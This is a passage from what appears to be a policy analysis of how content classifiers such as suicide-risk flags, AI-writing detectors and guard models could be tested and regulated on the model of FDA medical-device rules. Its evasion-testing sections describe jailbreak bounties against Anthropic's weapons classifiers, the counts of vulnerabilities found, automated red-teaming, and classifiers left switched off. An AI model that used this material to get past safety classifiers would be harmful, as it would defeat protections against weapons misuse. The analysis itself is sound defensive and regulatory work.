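If the cases in a sample are easier than those in real use, the classifier will look more accurate than it is, even if the sample has the right number of positives. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias.

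Suppose the suicide-risk classifier catches 98% of people who say plainly that they will kill themselves tonight, but only 70% of those who say it indirectly. If the two groups are equally common on the service, its true sensitivity is 84%. But if 90% of the positives in the test set are plain statements, the study will report 95%.

Negatives also vary in difficulty. Recipes and homework questions are easy for a classifier to leave unflagged, while song lyrics about death are hard. A random sample of negatives from the service contains both in the right proportions. But a developer who collects negatives elsewhere may leave out the hard ones, especially if the product is for a specialised service.

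*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on 1,100 harmful medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. Harmless clinical questions often mention overdoses, poisons and sedatives. Llama Guard 3 blocked one about drugs that relieve breathing distress in dying patients. According to the paper's appendix, a small version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 6.4% of the harmless questions and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%.

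The paper's main table, however, gives 7.4% and 5.3% for the same two models. ShieldGemma makes about a fifth as many false flags as the other model by the first set of figures, but only somewhat fewer by the table's. A regulator would have to ask for the raw counts before using either set. The harmless questions also came from medical licensing exams, and a frightened parent whose child has swallowed some pills would phrase a question differently. The study is good evidence that guard models can wrongly flag clinical questions, but it doesn't measure how often a hospital's own patients would be blocked.

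The harmful queries were also hard to classify. About 40% had a professional framing, such as a supposed toxicology report. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 46% of all the harmful queries, though it blocked almost none of the harmless ones.

The FDA encourages manufacturers to test on deliberately difficult cases within the intended use, which it calls stress testing. It advises against using the product's own errors to choose those cases. A classifier developer should report the stress test separately, since mixing hard cases into the main sample would inflate the overall error rates.

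### Results for different groups

A classifier can perform well on average but poorly for some groups. In 2023, for example, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors of AI writing on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of these essays as AI-written, but very few essays by American schoolchildren. This was probably because the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI writing, and such wording is also common in second-language writing.

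That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the best current detectors make so few false flags overall that a gap of this size is hardly possible. In the study of master's applications by Isley, Gaebler and Goel, Pangram wrongly judged at most 0.1% of essays to be "AI". If non-native speakers wrote a fifth of those essays, their rate could not have been above 0.5%, even if they had received every false flag. But when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts, the overall rate reached 2.8%, so the rate for a group of that size could have been as high as 14%. A low overall rate therefore limits the possible unfairness but doesn't rule it out, and a university should still ask for separate figures.

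Language remains a serious problem for guard models. Chu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, before retraining, missed 58 of 133 harmful prompts (44%) in Taiwanese usage. About 69% of the missed prompts were phrased as gossipy questions, a local internet style that often carries an insult. Meta does not list Chinese among the model's supported languages, so this use fell outside its stated purpose, but a deployer might easily assume that a model that can read Chinese can also moderate it. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guard models' accuracy also varies substantially between categories of harm.

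The main difficulty with subgroup results is sample size. The IDx-DR researchers found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but only 12 of the 819 people they analysed were Asian, so the trial could hardly have detected a problem in that group. If the suicide-risk study includes 30 positive conversations by second-language speakers and the classifier catches 27, its true sensitivity for them could be anywhere from 73% to 98%.

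Proving that a classifier meets every performance goal for every group would multiply the size of the study. The FDA asks for estimates and confidence intervals for important groups, but does not require enough cases for a formal test unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a group. A regulator of classifiers could usually do the same. For groups with a known risk of error, such as second-language writers for detectors of AI-written essays, it could reasonably require a large enough sample for a separate test.

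### Measuring the classifier and its reviewers together

The study so far measures only what the classifier flags, but what happens to people also depends on the reviewers. The improved classifier would produce about 900 true flags and 500 false ones a day. If reviewers acted on 85% of the true flags and 4% of the false ones, they would reach 765 of the 1,000 people at risk and needlessly trouble 20 others. The whole process would then have a sensitivity of 76.5%, compared with 90% for the classifier alone.

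The company can also use these figures to decide where to spend money. Raising the classifier's sensitivity to 95% would help the company reach about 43 more people a day. Raising the share of true flags that reviewers judge correctly to 95% would help it reach 90 more people a day.

In radiology, manufacturers measure the combined performance of doctor and software with a reader study, in which several doctors interpret the same scans with and without the software. In one common design, each doctor reads half the scans with it and half without, then swaps after at least four weeks, by which time they should have forgotten the scans. The FDA wants the doctors to make the decision they would make in practice, such as whether to call the patient back.

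This design would suit essay detectors well. Twenty teachers could each judge the same 200 essays with and without the detector's report, deciding each time whether to open a misconduct case. The most important result would be the change in false accusations. A detector with few false positives could still increase false accusations if teachers trusted it too much, or reduce them if teachers had previously relied on hunches. The 8,000 judgments would not be independent, because some teachers are stricter and some essays are harder to judge, so the confidence intervals must allow for both kinds of variation.

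For the suicide-risk classifier, the developer could give reviewers a queue of flagged conversations and measure how often they decide correctly. The queue should match the real proportion of true flags, which is about two in three. The FDA warns that readers may change their behaviour if they notice unusually many positives in a study. They may also be more careful, or less, when they know that their decisions have no consequences.

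A reader study of this queue leaves out the people the classifier missed. To find out whether the whole service helps more people than user reports alone, the company would need a field trial. The FDA notes that field trials can be impractical for rare diseases because they require so many patients. A chatbot with a million conversations a day has enough users, but it would be hard to justify withholding a promising safeguard from half of them. If the company can't hire enough reviewers to cover everyone at once, it could introduce the classifier in stages to randomly chosen groups of users and compare those who have it with those still waiting. Such a trial could supply the outcome evidence that class III products would need.

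### Using real conversations without exposing users

The best test material is also the most private. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives health information special protection, and companies may process it only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent. People also tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, so caution is warranted even where the law allows a study.

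Everyone in the IDx-DR trial gave written consent. A chatbot company could also ask its users for consent, but those who let strangers read their conversations about suicide may differ from those who refuse. Removing names protects privacy only partly, because the details of a person's life can identify them. Removing dates and places as well could make it impossible to tell whether the person meant to act within 24 hours.

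Public collections of real chats avoid some of these problems, but they contain few positives. Chu and colleagues screened and labelled 21,012 different prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot and found only 48 that were unsafe. They added posts from a public bulletin board and used a language model to write more, so almost half of the unsafe examples in their final collection were artificial. Artificial conversations are fine for analytical tests but are poor evidence of sensitivity, because a classifier may be better at recognising suicidal people in conversations written by a language model than in real ones.

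A better solution would be for an independent tester to install the frozen classifier on the chatbot company's own systems. Trained staff who already handle such conversations would label the sample there, and only the counts would leave those systems. This is easiest when the classifier's developer also runs the chatbot, since an outside vendor would need to partner with a chatbot company. The regulator would need the right to inspect a random sample of the labels on site, because it could not otherwise check them.

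The labellers will also find people whom the classifier missed and who may still be in danger. The protocol has to specify what the labellers should do, even if intervening makes it impossible to observe what would have happened otherwise.

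## Approving updates and testing against evasion

A performance study shows how well a classifier worked on the material that existed at the time. Such a result usually holds for years for a medical test, but it may not for a classifier, because people, unlike diseases, can work out how to evade a test. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon can rephrase a refused request until one version gets through, and then tell others how.

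This is the strongest objection to copying the medical model. Medicine has a few partial parallels. In 2006, Swedish researchers found a strain of chlamydia that two widely used products missed because it lacked the piece of DNA the tests targeted. Infected people got negative results, went untreated and passed the strain on, so it became common in regions that used those tests. But the bacterium had lost that DNA by chance, and such cases are rare enough for manufacturers to handle one at a time.

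New AI models also change what a classifier has to detect, even when nobody is trying to evade it. In the comparison by Jabarian and Imas, Originality.ai missed far more text from one language model than from another at the same cut-off. A detector's sensitivity could therefore drop as soon as a popular chatbot switches to a new model.

Developers respond by updating their classifiers, and a slow review would keep the weaker version in use. Suppose an update would raise the suicide-risk classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 93% and so identify 30 more people each day. If the review took 90 days, the FDA's target for deciding on 510(k) applications, the old version would miss about 2,700 people whom the new one would have identified.

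Updates can also do harm. Kim cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed patients in the 1980s after its manufacturer reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking that it suited the new one. If an unreviewed update cut the classifier's sensitivity to 80%, the service would miss 100 more people a day.

### How change control plans work

Most medical AI does not learn while in use. *AEGIS* notes that manufacturers generally lock the software once a regulator has authorized it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a manufacturer normally has to file a new 510(k) or a supplement to its premarket approval to make a significant change. The FDA reviews a change control plan along with the original submission, and the manufacturer can then make any change the plan covers without filing again.

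The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued that August. It has the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 version:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform after it.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, with a pass mark for every test.
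- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

The 2024 text recommends that a plan include a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A manufacturer might retrain the software on new data of the same kind, accept images from another make of scanner, or improve the software for a subgroup of patients it already covers. A change to the intended use does not qualify. A change to the plan generally needs a new submission, as do most significant changes that the plan does not mention. A manufacturer that releases such a change without a new submission is generally selling an illegal product, which the FDA can seize.

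If a change fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change, but the FDA allows a retest when the manufacturer finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. A regulator of classifiers should require new test data for any retest, because a developer who repeats a test often enough will eventually pass by luck.

The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the version before it. This prevents a slow decline. If each update were compared only with the previous version and could be one percentage point less sensitive, ten updates could lower a classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

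Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a scarring disease of the lungs), has gone through this process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the update. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity endpoints as the original, on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. The manufacturer also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one for important subgroups.

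Few manufacturers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them in only 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers could not identify the reason. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), but it probably left some devices out, since Kim counted 235 authorizations that year. Content classifiers need updates far more often than most medical software, so their developers would have more to gain from these plans.

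The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change during the initial assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

Kim objects more broadly that the FDA has been moving its checks from before sale to after, despite a poor record of acting on problems after sale. A change control plan still requires a test before each release, but the manufacturer runs that test, and the FDA does not intend to re-review the changes afterwards. For class III classifiers, an independent tester could run each test and send the result to the regulator on the day of release, which would add little delay.

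Developers don't control every update, because many classifiers run on a language model that another company may change at any time. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options the agency is considering for such cases, from keeping internal records to getting FDA authorization beforehand. A regulator of classifiers could require the developer to use a fixed version of the underlying model and treat any switch as a separate update.

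### A plan for the suicide-risk classifier

Suppose the regulator has cleared the improved suicide-risk classifier, which produces about 900 true flags and 500 false ones a day. Its goals are a sensitivity of at least 85% and a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. A short plan might permit three changes:

| Permitted change | Test before full release | Condition for rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer conversations of the kind already covered | Meets both goals on new test conversations, and finds at least as many people as the current version in a side-by-side run | For three days in a row, fewer than 800 true flags or more than 1,000 false ones |
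| Adapting the classifier to a new version of the chatbot | Meets both goals in a one-week trial with 5% of users | The same limits |
| Urgent patch for wording that the classifier misses | Finds more people than the current version in a side-by-side run, with at most 200 extra false flags a day | The same limits, or no successful full study within 60 days |

In a side-by-side run, both versions score the same day's conversations, but only the current one sends flags to reviewers. Labellers then read the conversations on which the two disagree. Suppose the new version alone flags 120 conversations, 40 of them correctly, and the old version alone flags 90, 15 of them correctly. The new version would correctly flag 25 more conversations a day and add 5 false flags. If two labellers each spend two minutes on each of these 210 conversations, they need 14 hours in total. The run cannot measure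 sensitivity because nobody reads the conversations that both versions missed, so retraining also requires a full test.

The classifier reads the chatbot's replies too, so a new chatbot can change the classifier's accuracy even if users behave as before. A one-week trial with 5% of users would produce 350,000 conversations, about 350 of them positive. That is close to the number the original study needed, though the developer would still have to find and label them. If the trial or the later release goes badly, restoring the old classifier may not help, because nobody has tested it with the new chatbot. The company must keep the old chatbot available as well.

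The urgent patch is the riskiest of the three because the company can release it after a day's testing. The 60-day deadline limits how long a patch can stay in use on so little evidence.

The rollback limits use numbers that reviewers produce anyway. A thousand false flags a day corresponds to roughly the 0.1% goal, and chance alone would very rarely reduce 900 true flags to below 800. Detecting a slower decline requires separate monitoring.

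Under the plan, the developer could not add Spanish, include teenagers, flag people who intend to die within a week, or send flags directly to the police. Each of these would change the intended use and need a new submission.

### Reporting resistance to evasion

A developer can report sensitivity as one number because ordinary users are not trying to defeat the classifier. Resistance to evasion depends on how hard someone tries. A submission should therefore report results by level of effort, as in this invented example for a classifier that guards a chatbot against weapons requests:

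| Level | Testers | Time allowed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 100 ordinary users | 1 hour each | 2 |
| Skilled | 20 paid testers | 40 hours each | 3 |
| Expert | 3 specialist teams with automated tools | 400 hours each | 1 |

The protocol must define a successful evasion before testing starts. The definition should require that the tester obtained something useful, because evasion techniques often make the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32% under two evasion techniques. A developer should not assume that evasion will always ruin the answer, because an evader might still find a technique that reduces accuracy less.

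A small number of testers leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 3 of 20 skilled testers succeed, the true share who would succeed could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The average tester also matters less than in a medical study, because once one person finds a method and posts it online, a casual user can copy it in minutes. The regulator should therefore pay particular attention to how long the first success took and how quickly the developer can fix the fault.

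Hours of effort also become a worse measure as AI improves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared the system with bug bounties it had run between April and September 2026, which paid outsiders for each weakness they found. The system did better than the human participants in 23 of 24 tests and took less than 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*. A classifier that withstood 1,000 hours of human effort in 2025 may not withstand 48 hours of automated effort now. Submissions should state the hours, cost and tools of each test, and the results should expire, perhaps after six months. The operators of the British accreditation scheme must also decide when a tool needs re-accreditation.

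Developers can also run the classifier on a collection of past evasion attempts. This takes little effort and shows whether an update has reopened an old gap, but it reveals little about how the classifier will handle new methods. An independent tester should hold the collection and follow the FDA's conditions for reusing test cases, such as adding new ones regularly and showing the developer only totals. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks on modified devices, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes.

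The amount of evasion testing should depend on what the classifier is used for. Casual testing would probably be enough for a classifier that flags suicidal crises, because few people in crisis will spend 40 hours avoiding a flag, although some will choose their words so that nobody intervenes. A weapons filter needs all three levels of testing.

### Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers

Anthropic has published more about testing against evasion than most developers, so its tests of constitutional classifiers show what a submission might contain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 machine-written evasion attempts on a Claude model. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and added about 24% to the cost of running the model.

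Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, then compared four designs. They paid outside testers to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and each answer had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

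| Design | Computing cost relative to the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
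| Newest system | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement in the paper is the newest system's lower cost. The system uses a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity as the model writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. If the older system added 24% to the cost of running the model, the newest would add less than 1%.

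The evidence on refusals is also good, because Anthropic ran the newest system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. The paper contrasts the resulting refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older system in the paper's own comparison refused only 0.073%, so the improvement over that version is modest. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the rate of wrong ones is somewhat lower, though it may be much higher for scientists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so a regulator should ask for a separate figure for biologists and chemists.

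The evidence that the newest system is harder to evade is weaker than the table suggests. If it were no better than the older one, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the newest system without finding a method that worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme found such a method for the third design either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A regulator that had seen only the bounty results would have overestimated that design.

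A probe also has to be retrained for each new model, because it depends on that model's internal activity. A newer Anthropic method, in which Claude assesses each conversation itself after replying, has the same problem. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, at a 1% false positive rate. The reference is another classifier, so the 78% is positive percent agreement, not sensitivity. Since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. A company therefore can't reliably estimate how much misuse it has from its existing classifiers.

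Tests like these also assume that the classifier is switched on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A clearance would have to specify where the classifier must run, and the regulator would have to check that it runs there.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

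Buyers of a classifier and the people whose content it screens need to know how well it works, but publishing a list of its weaknesses would help evaders. Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should remain secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A classifier has no key, so keeping its details secret gives some protection, at least until evaders discover them by trial and error.

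Some figures help evaders much more than others. The false positive rate on ordinary content helps them little, and it is what a wrongly accused student most needs to know. The developer should always publish it, along with the intended use, the date of the last test, the overall sensitivity and how much effort testers spent. Successful evasion attempts and the test items should stay secret.

Deciding whether to publish results for each language and type of harm is harder. An evader who learns that a guard model misses 44% of harmful prompts in one language will switch to that language, but a company about to launch in that language also needs the figure. The developer could give such results to deployers under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a list of the languages and types of harm for which the model met the goal.

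The FDA handles a similar conflict with confidential submissions and public summaries. It recommends that the summary for a device with a change control plan cover the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance each change must reach and how users will learn of updates. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. But Dabek and colleagues found that only 72% of plans publicly reported all four elements they looked for. Among AI developers, Anthropic publishes redacted versions of its risk assessments, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of the redactions.

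Confidentiality also lets a developer hide poor results by calling them sensitive. The regulator should therefore see everything the developer withholds from the public summary and require a reason for each omission. The independent tester could keep the successful evasion attempts and let the regulator's staff inspect them on site, since a government file of working methods would be a target for theft.

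## Monitoring errors after release

Rollback limits catch an update that suddenly makes a classifier worse, but not a slow decline or a fault that the original study missed. Finding those requires collecting errors for as long as the product is in use, which device regulators call post-market surveillance.

### How device regulators learn of failures

The American system relies on reports of individual events. A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would likely cause such harm. The deadline falls to five working days when the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the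 manufacturer. Hospitals need not report malfunctions, according to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. The agency's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using them to calculate error rates or compare devices, because many events go unreported and nobody records how often each device is used. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* says the FDA launched a single system in March 2026 for reports on most of the products it regulates and planned to add devices in May. The new system would not by itself supply the missing usage figures.

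The FDA can also order a manufacturer to collect data on a product already on sale, under Section 522 of the device statute. Coleman and Pencina (2025) note in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely. If a product is faulty, the manufacturer usually recalls it voluntarily, which for software often means releasing a corrected version. The FDA can order a recall if the manufacturer fails to act (RAPS, *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*).

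European law requires more of the manufacturers of diagnostic tests. They must plan and carry out post-market performance follow-up, which gathers evidence of a test's accuracy in ordinary use. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone died and two if there is a serious threat to public health. They must also report a significant rise in wrong results compared with the performance they stated, even if no single error did serious harm. That last duty would suit classifiers best. A classifier that meets its goals can still make hundreds of wrong flags a day, so a doubling of that number is evidence of a problem in a way that a single additional error is not.

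### What the reports reveal about AI devices

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. Their manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting, so the count doesn't show that the two products were unusually bad. A remote heart monitor had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

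None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not include whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Some reports were in the wrong category. The database listed two deaths, but according to the text of both reports, the device was not the cause. In another case, a patient with a false negative heart result later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that the error came from one of its analysts rather than the software.

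It is often impossible to tell from an error report whether the AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and judged that 108 might relate to AI, while another 148 contained too little information to decide. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes the same problem with TruDi, a surgical navigation system. Two patients who had strokes blame its AI in lawsuits. The company that now owns TruDi replies that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong.

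Manufacturers can also combine many events in one summary report. In 2019 the FDA announced that it was ending a long-running summary reporting programme, but it continued to allow summaries under unpublished exemptions. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study that found 57% of summary reports identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly gave the number of events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events. These figures cover all kinds of devices, but a classifier regulator that accepted summaries would also be tempted to accept vague ones.

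Reports are also a poor early warning. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices until August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, after a median of 15 months. For 22 of the 43, the study found no report in MAUDE and no safety notice on the websites of 18 European regulators. Some manufacturers probably found the fault themselves, and searching by product name may have missed some records. Another study, covered by MedTech Dive, found that about 43% of AI device recalls took place within a year of authorization, so monitoring should be most intensive at the start.

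The deepest problem, which better forms would not solve, is that many AI errors are visible only when someone compares many predictions with what was true. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single prediction is a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy.

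### What a classifier's logs can show

Monitoring is in one respect easier for a content classifier than for a medical device, because the deployer's servers can record every score, verdict and software version. This makes the usage figures that MAUDE lacks available from the first day. Errors among the items the classifier did not flag are harder to find, because nobody reviews those items.

Suppose the suicide-risk classifier still has 90% sensitivity some months after release, but its specificity has slipped to 99.9%, the lowest its clearance allows. A day's million conversations then divide like this:

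| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At imminent risk | 900 | 100 |
| Not at imminent risk | 999 | 998,001 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 |

Reviewers read all 1,899 flagged conversations, so the company knows every day that about 47% of its flags are correct. But it learns nothing about sensitivity, because the reviewers would see the same queue if the classifier were missing 900 people a day instead of 100.

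The company could look for misses by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, but the sample would have to be large because only about 1 in 10,000 of these conversations is a miss. An audit of 10,000 would find one miss on average, and more than a third of such audits would find none. Finding exactly one would be compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 62% to nearly 100%. To estimate the number of misses to within 50% either way, which would place sensitivity between about 86% and 95%, the company would have to label about 153,000 conversations. At two minutes each, this would take about 5,100 hours.

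As an inexpensive supplement, the company could insert a few hundred artificial conversations, all clearly positive, into each day's traffic and check that the classifier flags them. This would provide little evidence of how well the classifier recognises real people, but the company would learn within hours if someone had switched it off. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were switched off for contractor traffic for 11 months.

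### Stratified sampling for misses

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose a way to find misses with fewer labels. It extends the idea behind the enriched sample, which divided conversations into those that a screen had marked and the rest:

1. A separate model scores every item that the classifier left unflagged.
2. The auditor sorts the items by score into bins of equal size, such as eight.
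3. People label a small pilot sample, such as 50 items, from each bin.
4. The auditor spends the remaining labels where they reduce uncertainty most.
5. The auditor weights each bin's result by the bin's share of all the items.

For the fourth step, the best number of labels for a bin is proportional to N × √(p × (1 − p)), where N is the number of items in the bin and p is the share that are misses, estimated from the pilot sample. Larger bins and bins with a more even mix of misses and other items therefore get more labels. A poor scoring model makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people still decide which items are misses.

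Wei and colleagues tested stratified sampling on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. Their crude keyword filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments, even though its accuracy was nearly 95%. With the best settings, stratified sampling halved the number of labels they needed to discover how few the filter caught.

They then estimated how many personal attacks moderators had removed from six Reddit forums in December 2022. For each forum, they labelled 400 of the comments still visible:

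| Forum | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.6% |

These estimates of recall (also called sensitivity) are upper limits. The researchers could not see the removed comments, so they assumed that every one was a personal attack, but r/legaladvice removes many comments just for being off topic. They also could not separate removals by software from removals by people.

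The paper's confidence intervals are much too narrow. For r/politics it gives a recall of 9.2% to 10.7%, which implies that 400 labels were enough to estimate the share of attacks to within about 8%. But the same table shows that estimating it to within 20% takes 1,033 labels. A realistic interval for recall would be roughly 8% to 14%. For r/legaladvice, where the labellers found only six attacks, it would be about 70% to 93%. Recall still differs between the two forums, but these wider intervals contradict the paper's conclusion that a few hours of labelling can give tight estimates.

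On Reddit, stratification reduced the labels needed by 15% to 42%. That would not be enough for the suicide-risk classifier, whose misses are hundreds of times rarer, so its auditor would need a scoring model much better at finding them. Suppose another developer's model picks out the 10,000 most worrying unflagged conversations each day, and these contain 80 of the 100 misses. The formula would assign about a sixth of the labels to this group, and the total would fall from 153,000 to about 44,000. Three people could label that many every quarter. The estimate would still be imprecise, because each miss they found outside the group would add 27 a day to it. The regulator should therefore also look at several quarters together.

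### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union already requires platforms to publish some information about their classifiers' errors. Under Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, most providers must report on content moderation at least once a year and, if they use automated tools, include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to report every six months and break these indicators down by official language of the member states.

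The Act does not define accuracy, however. On the day in the table above, the suicide-risk classifier had an accuracy of 99.89%. A company could truthfully report its "rate of error" as 0.1% (the share of harmless conversations flagged), 10% (the share of people at risk missed), or 53% (the share of flags that were wrong).

Platforms have chosen different measures. Meta has reported the share of automated removals that it later reversed, which depends on how many users complain. Snap has had moderators recheck random samples of its automated decisions, and its figure depends on how often they disagree with the software. Neither measures what the software missed. As Wei and colleagues point out, Facebook, YouTube and Snap also publish estimates of how common forbidden material is on their services, and a platform that can estimate this could estimate recall with little more work.

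Even if two platforms published recall, their figures might not be comparable. One could count illegal posts and the other breaches of its own rules. One could look for misses among all visible posts, and the other only among posts that users had reported, where misses are easier to find. A video that a million people watched might count once or a million times. The European Commission has adopted common templates for reports from 2026 onwards, but a common format helps only if platforms measure the same thing.

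Wei and colleagues argue that precision and recall are the measures that suit the law's purpose, since a wrongly removed post interferes with freedom of expression and a missed one can leave people exposed to discrimination. They suggest that platforms report the four underlying counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives), from which anyone can calculate the other measures. For cleared classifiers, a regulator could go further and fix the definition of a positive, the population and the unit in the statement of intended use. Figures would then be comparable between products with the same intended use, but still not between an insult filter and a terrorism classifier.

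### What appeals reveal

Appeals can reveal classifier errors, but the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people affected. Under the Digital Services Act, users of all but the smallest platforms have at least six months to contest a moderation decision, and the platform can't rely on software alone to decide the appeal.

A hypothetical platform's classifier removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. A fifth of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, as do 2% of the others. Of the appealed posts, the platform restores 90% of those it wrongly removed and 5% of those it rightly removed.

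| | Wrongly removed | Rightly removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| Posts restored | 180 | 9 | 189 |

The platform could report that it reversed 1.9% of removals, or that 50% of appeals succeeded, but the true error rate is 10%. If the platform hid its appeal button and half as many people appealed, the share of removals reversed would fall to about 0.9%, which would look like an improvement.

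The bias is also uneven, because people who write the platform's main language well or earn money from their posts are more likely to appeal. Errors against everyone else will therefore seem rarer than they are. The regulator can correct for this with little extra work by requiring a second review of a random sample of uncontested removals. In this example, a sample of 500 would include about 42 errors, enough to show that the real error rate is several times the reported one.

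Appeals are more useful as a warning. If they double in a week for one language or type of post, something has probably changed, and reading them will often show what. They can also reveal posts the classifier missed, since people who report a post may contest the platform's decision to leave it up. Appeals are almost useless for the suicide-risk classifier, because users never learn that a reviewer read and closed their conversation, and someone the classifier missed has no decision to appeal.

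### Who reports to whom

When one firm develops a classifier and another deploys it, the deployer has the evidence of errors after release, even though the developer holds the clearance. Hospitals and manufacturers are in the same position with medical devices, and exempting hospitals from reporting malfunctions is a weakness in the device rules. Deployers of classifiers should have to report malfunctions, because they are often the only ones who could notice them.

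A workable division would have the deployer keep logs, run the audits and send the counts to the developer every month. The deployer would also report any death or other grave harm that may have followed an error to both the developer and the regulator within ten working days. The developer would combine the counts from all its customers, since only it can see that a fault at one is also occurring at others. It would then investigate and report to the regulator under the same 30-day and five-day limits as a device manufacturer. Where one firm is both developer and deployer, an independent tester should run the audits, since otherwise nobody outside the firm would see the results.

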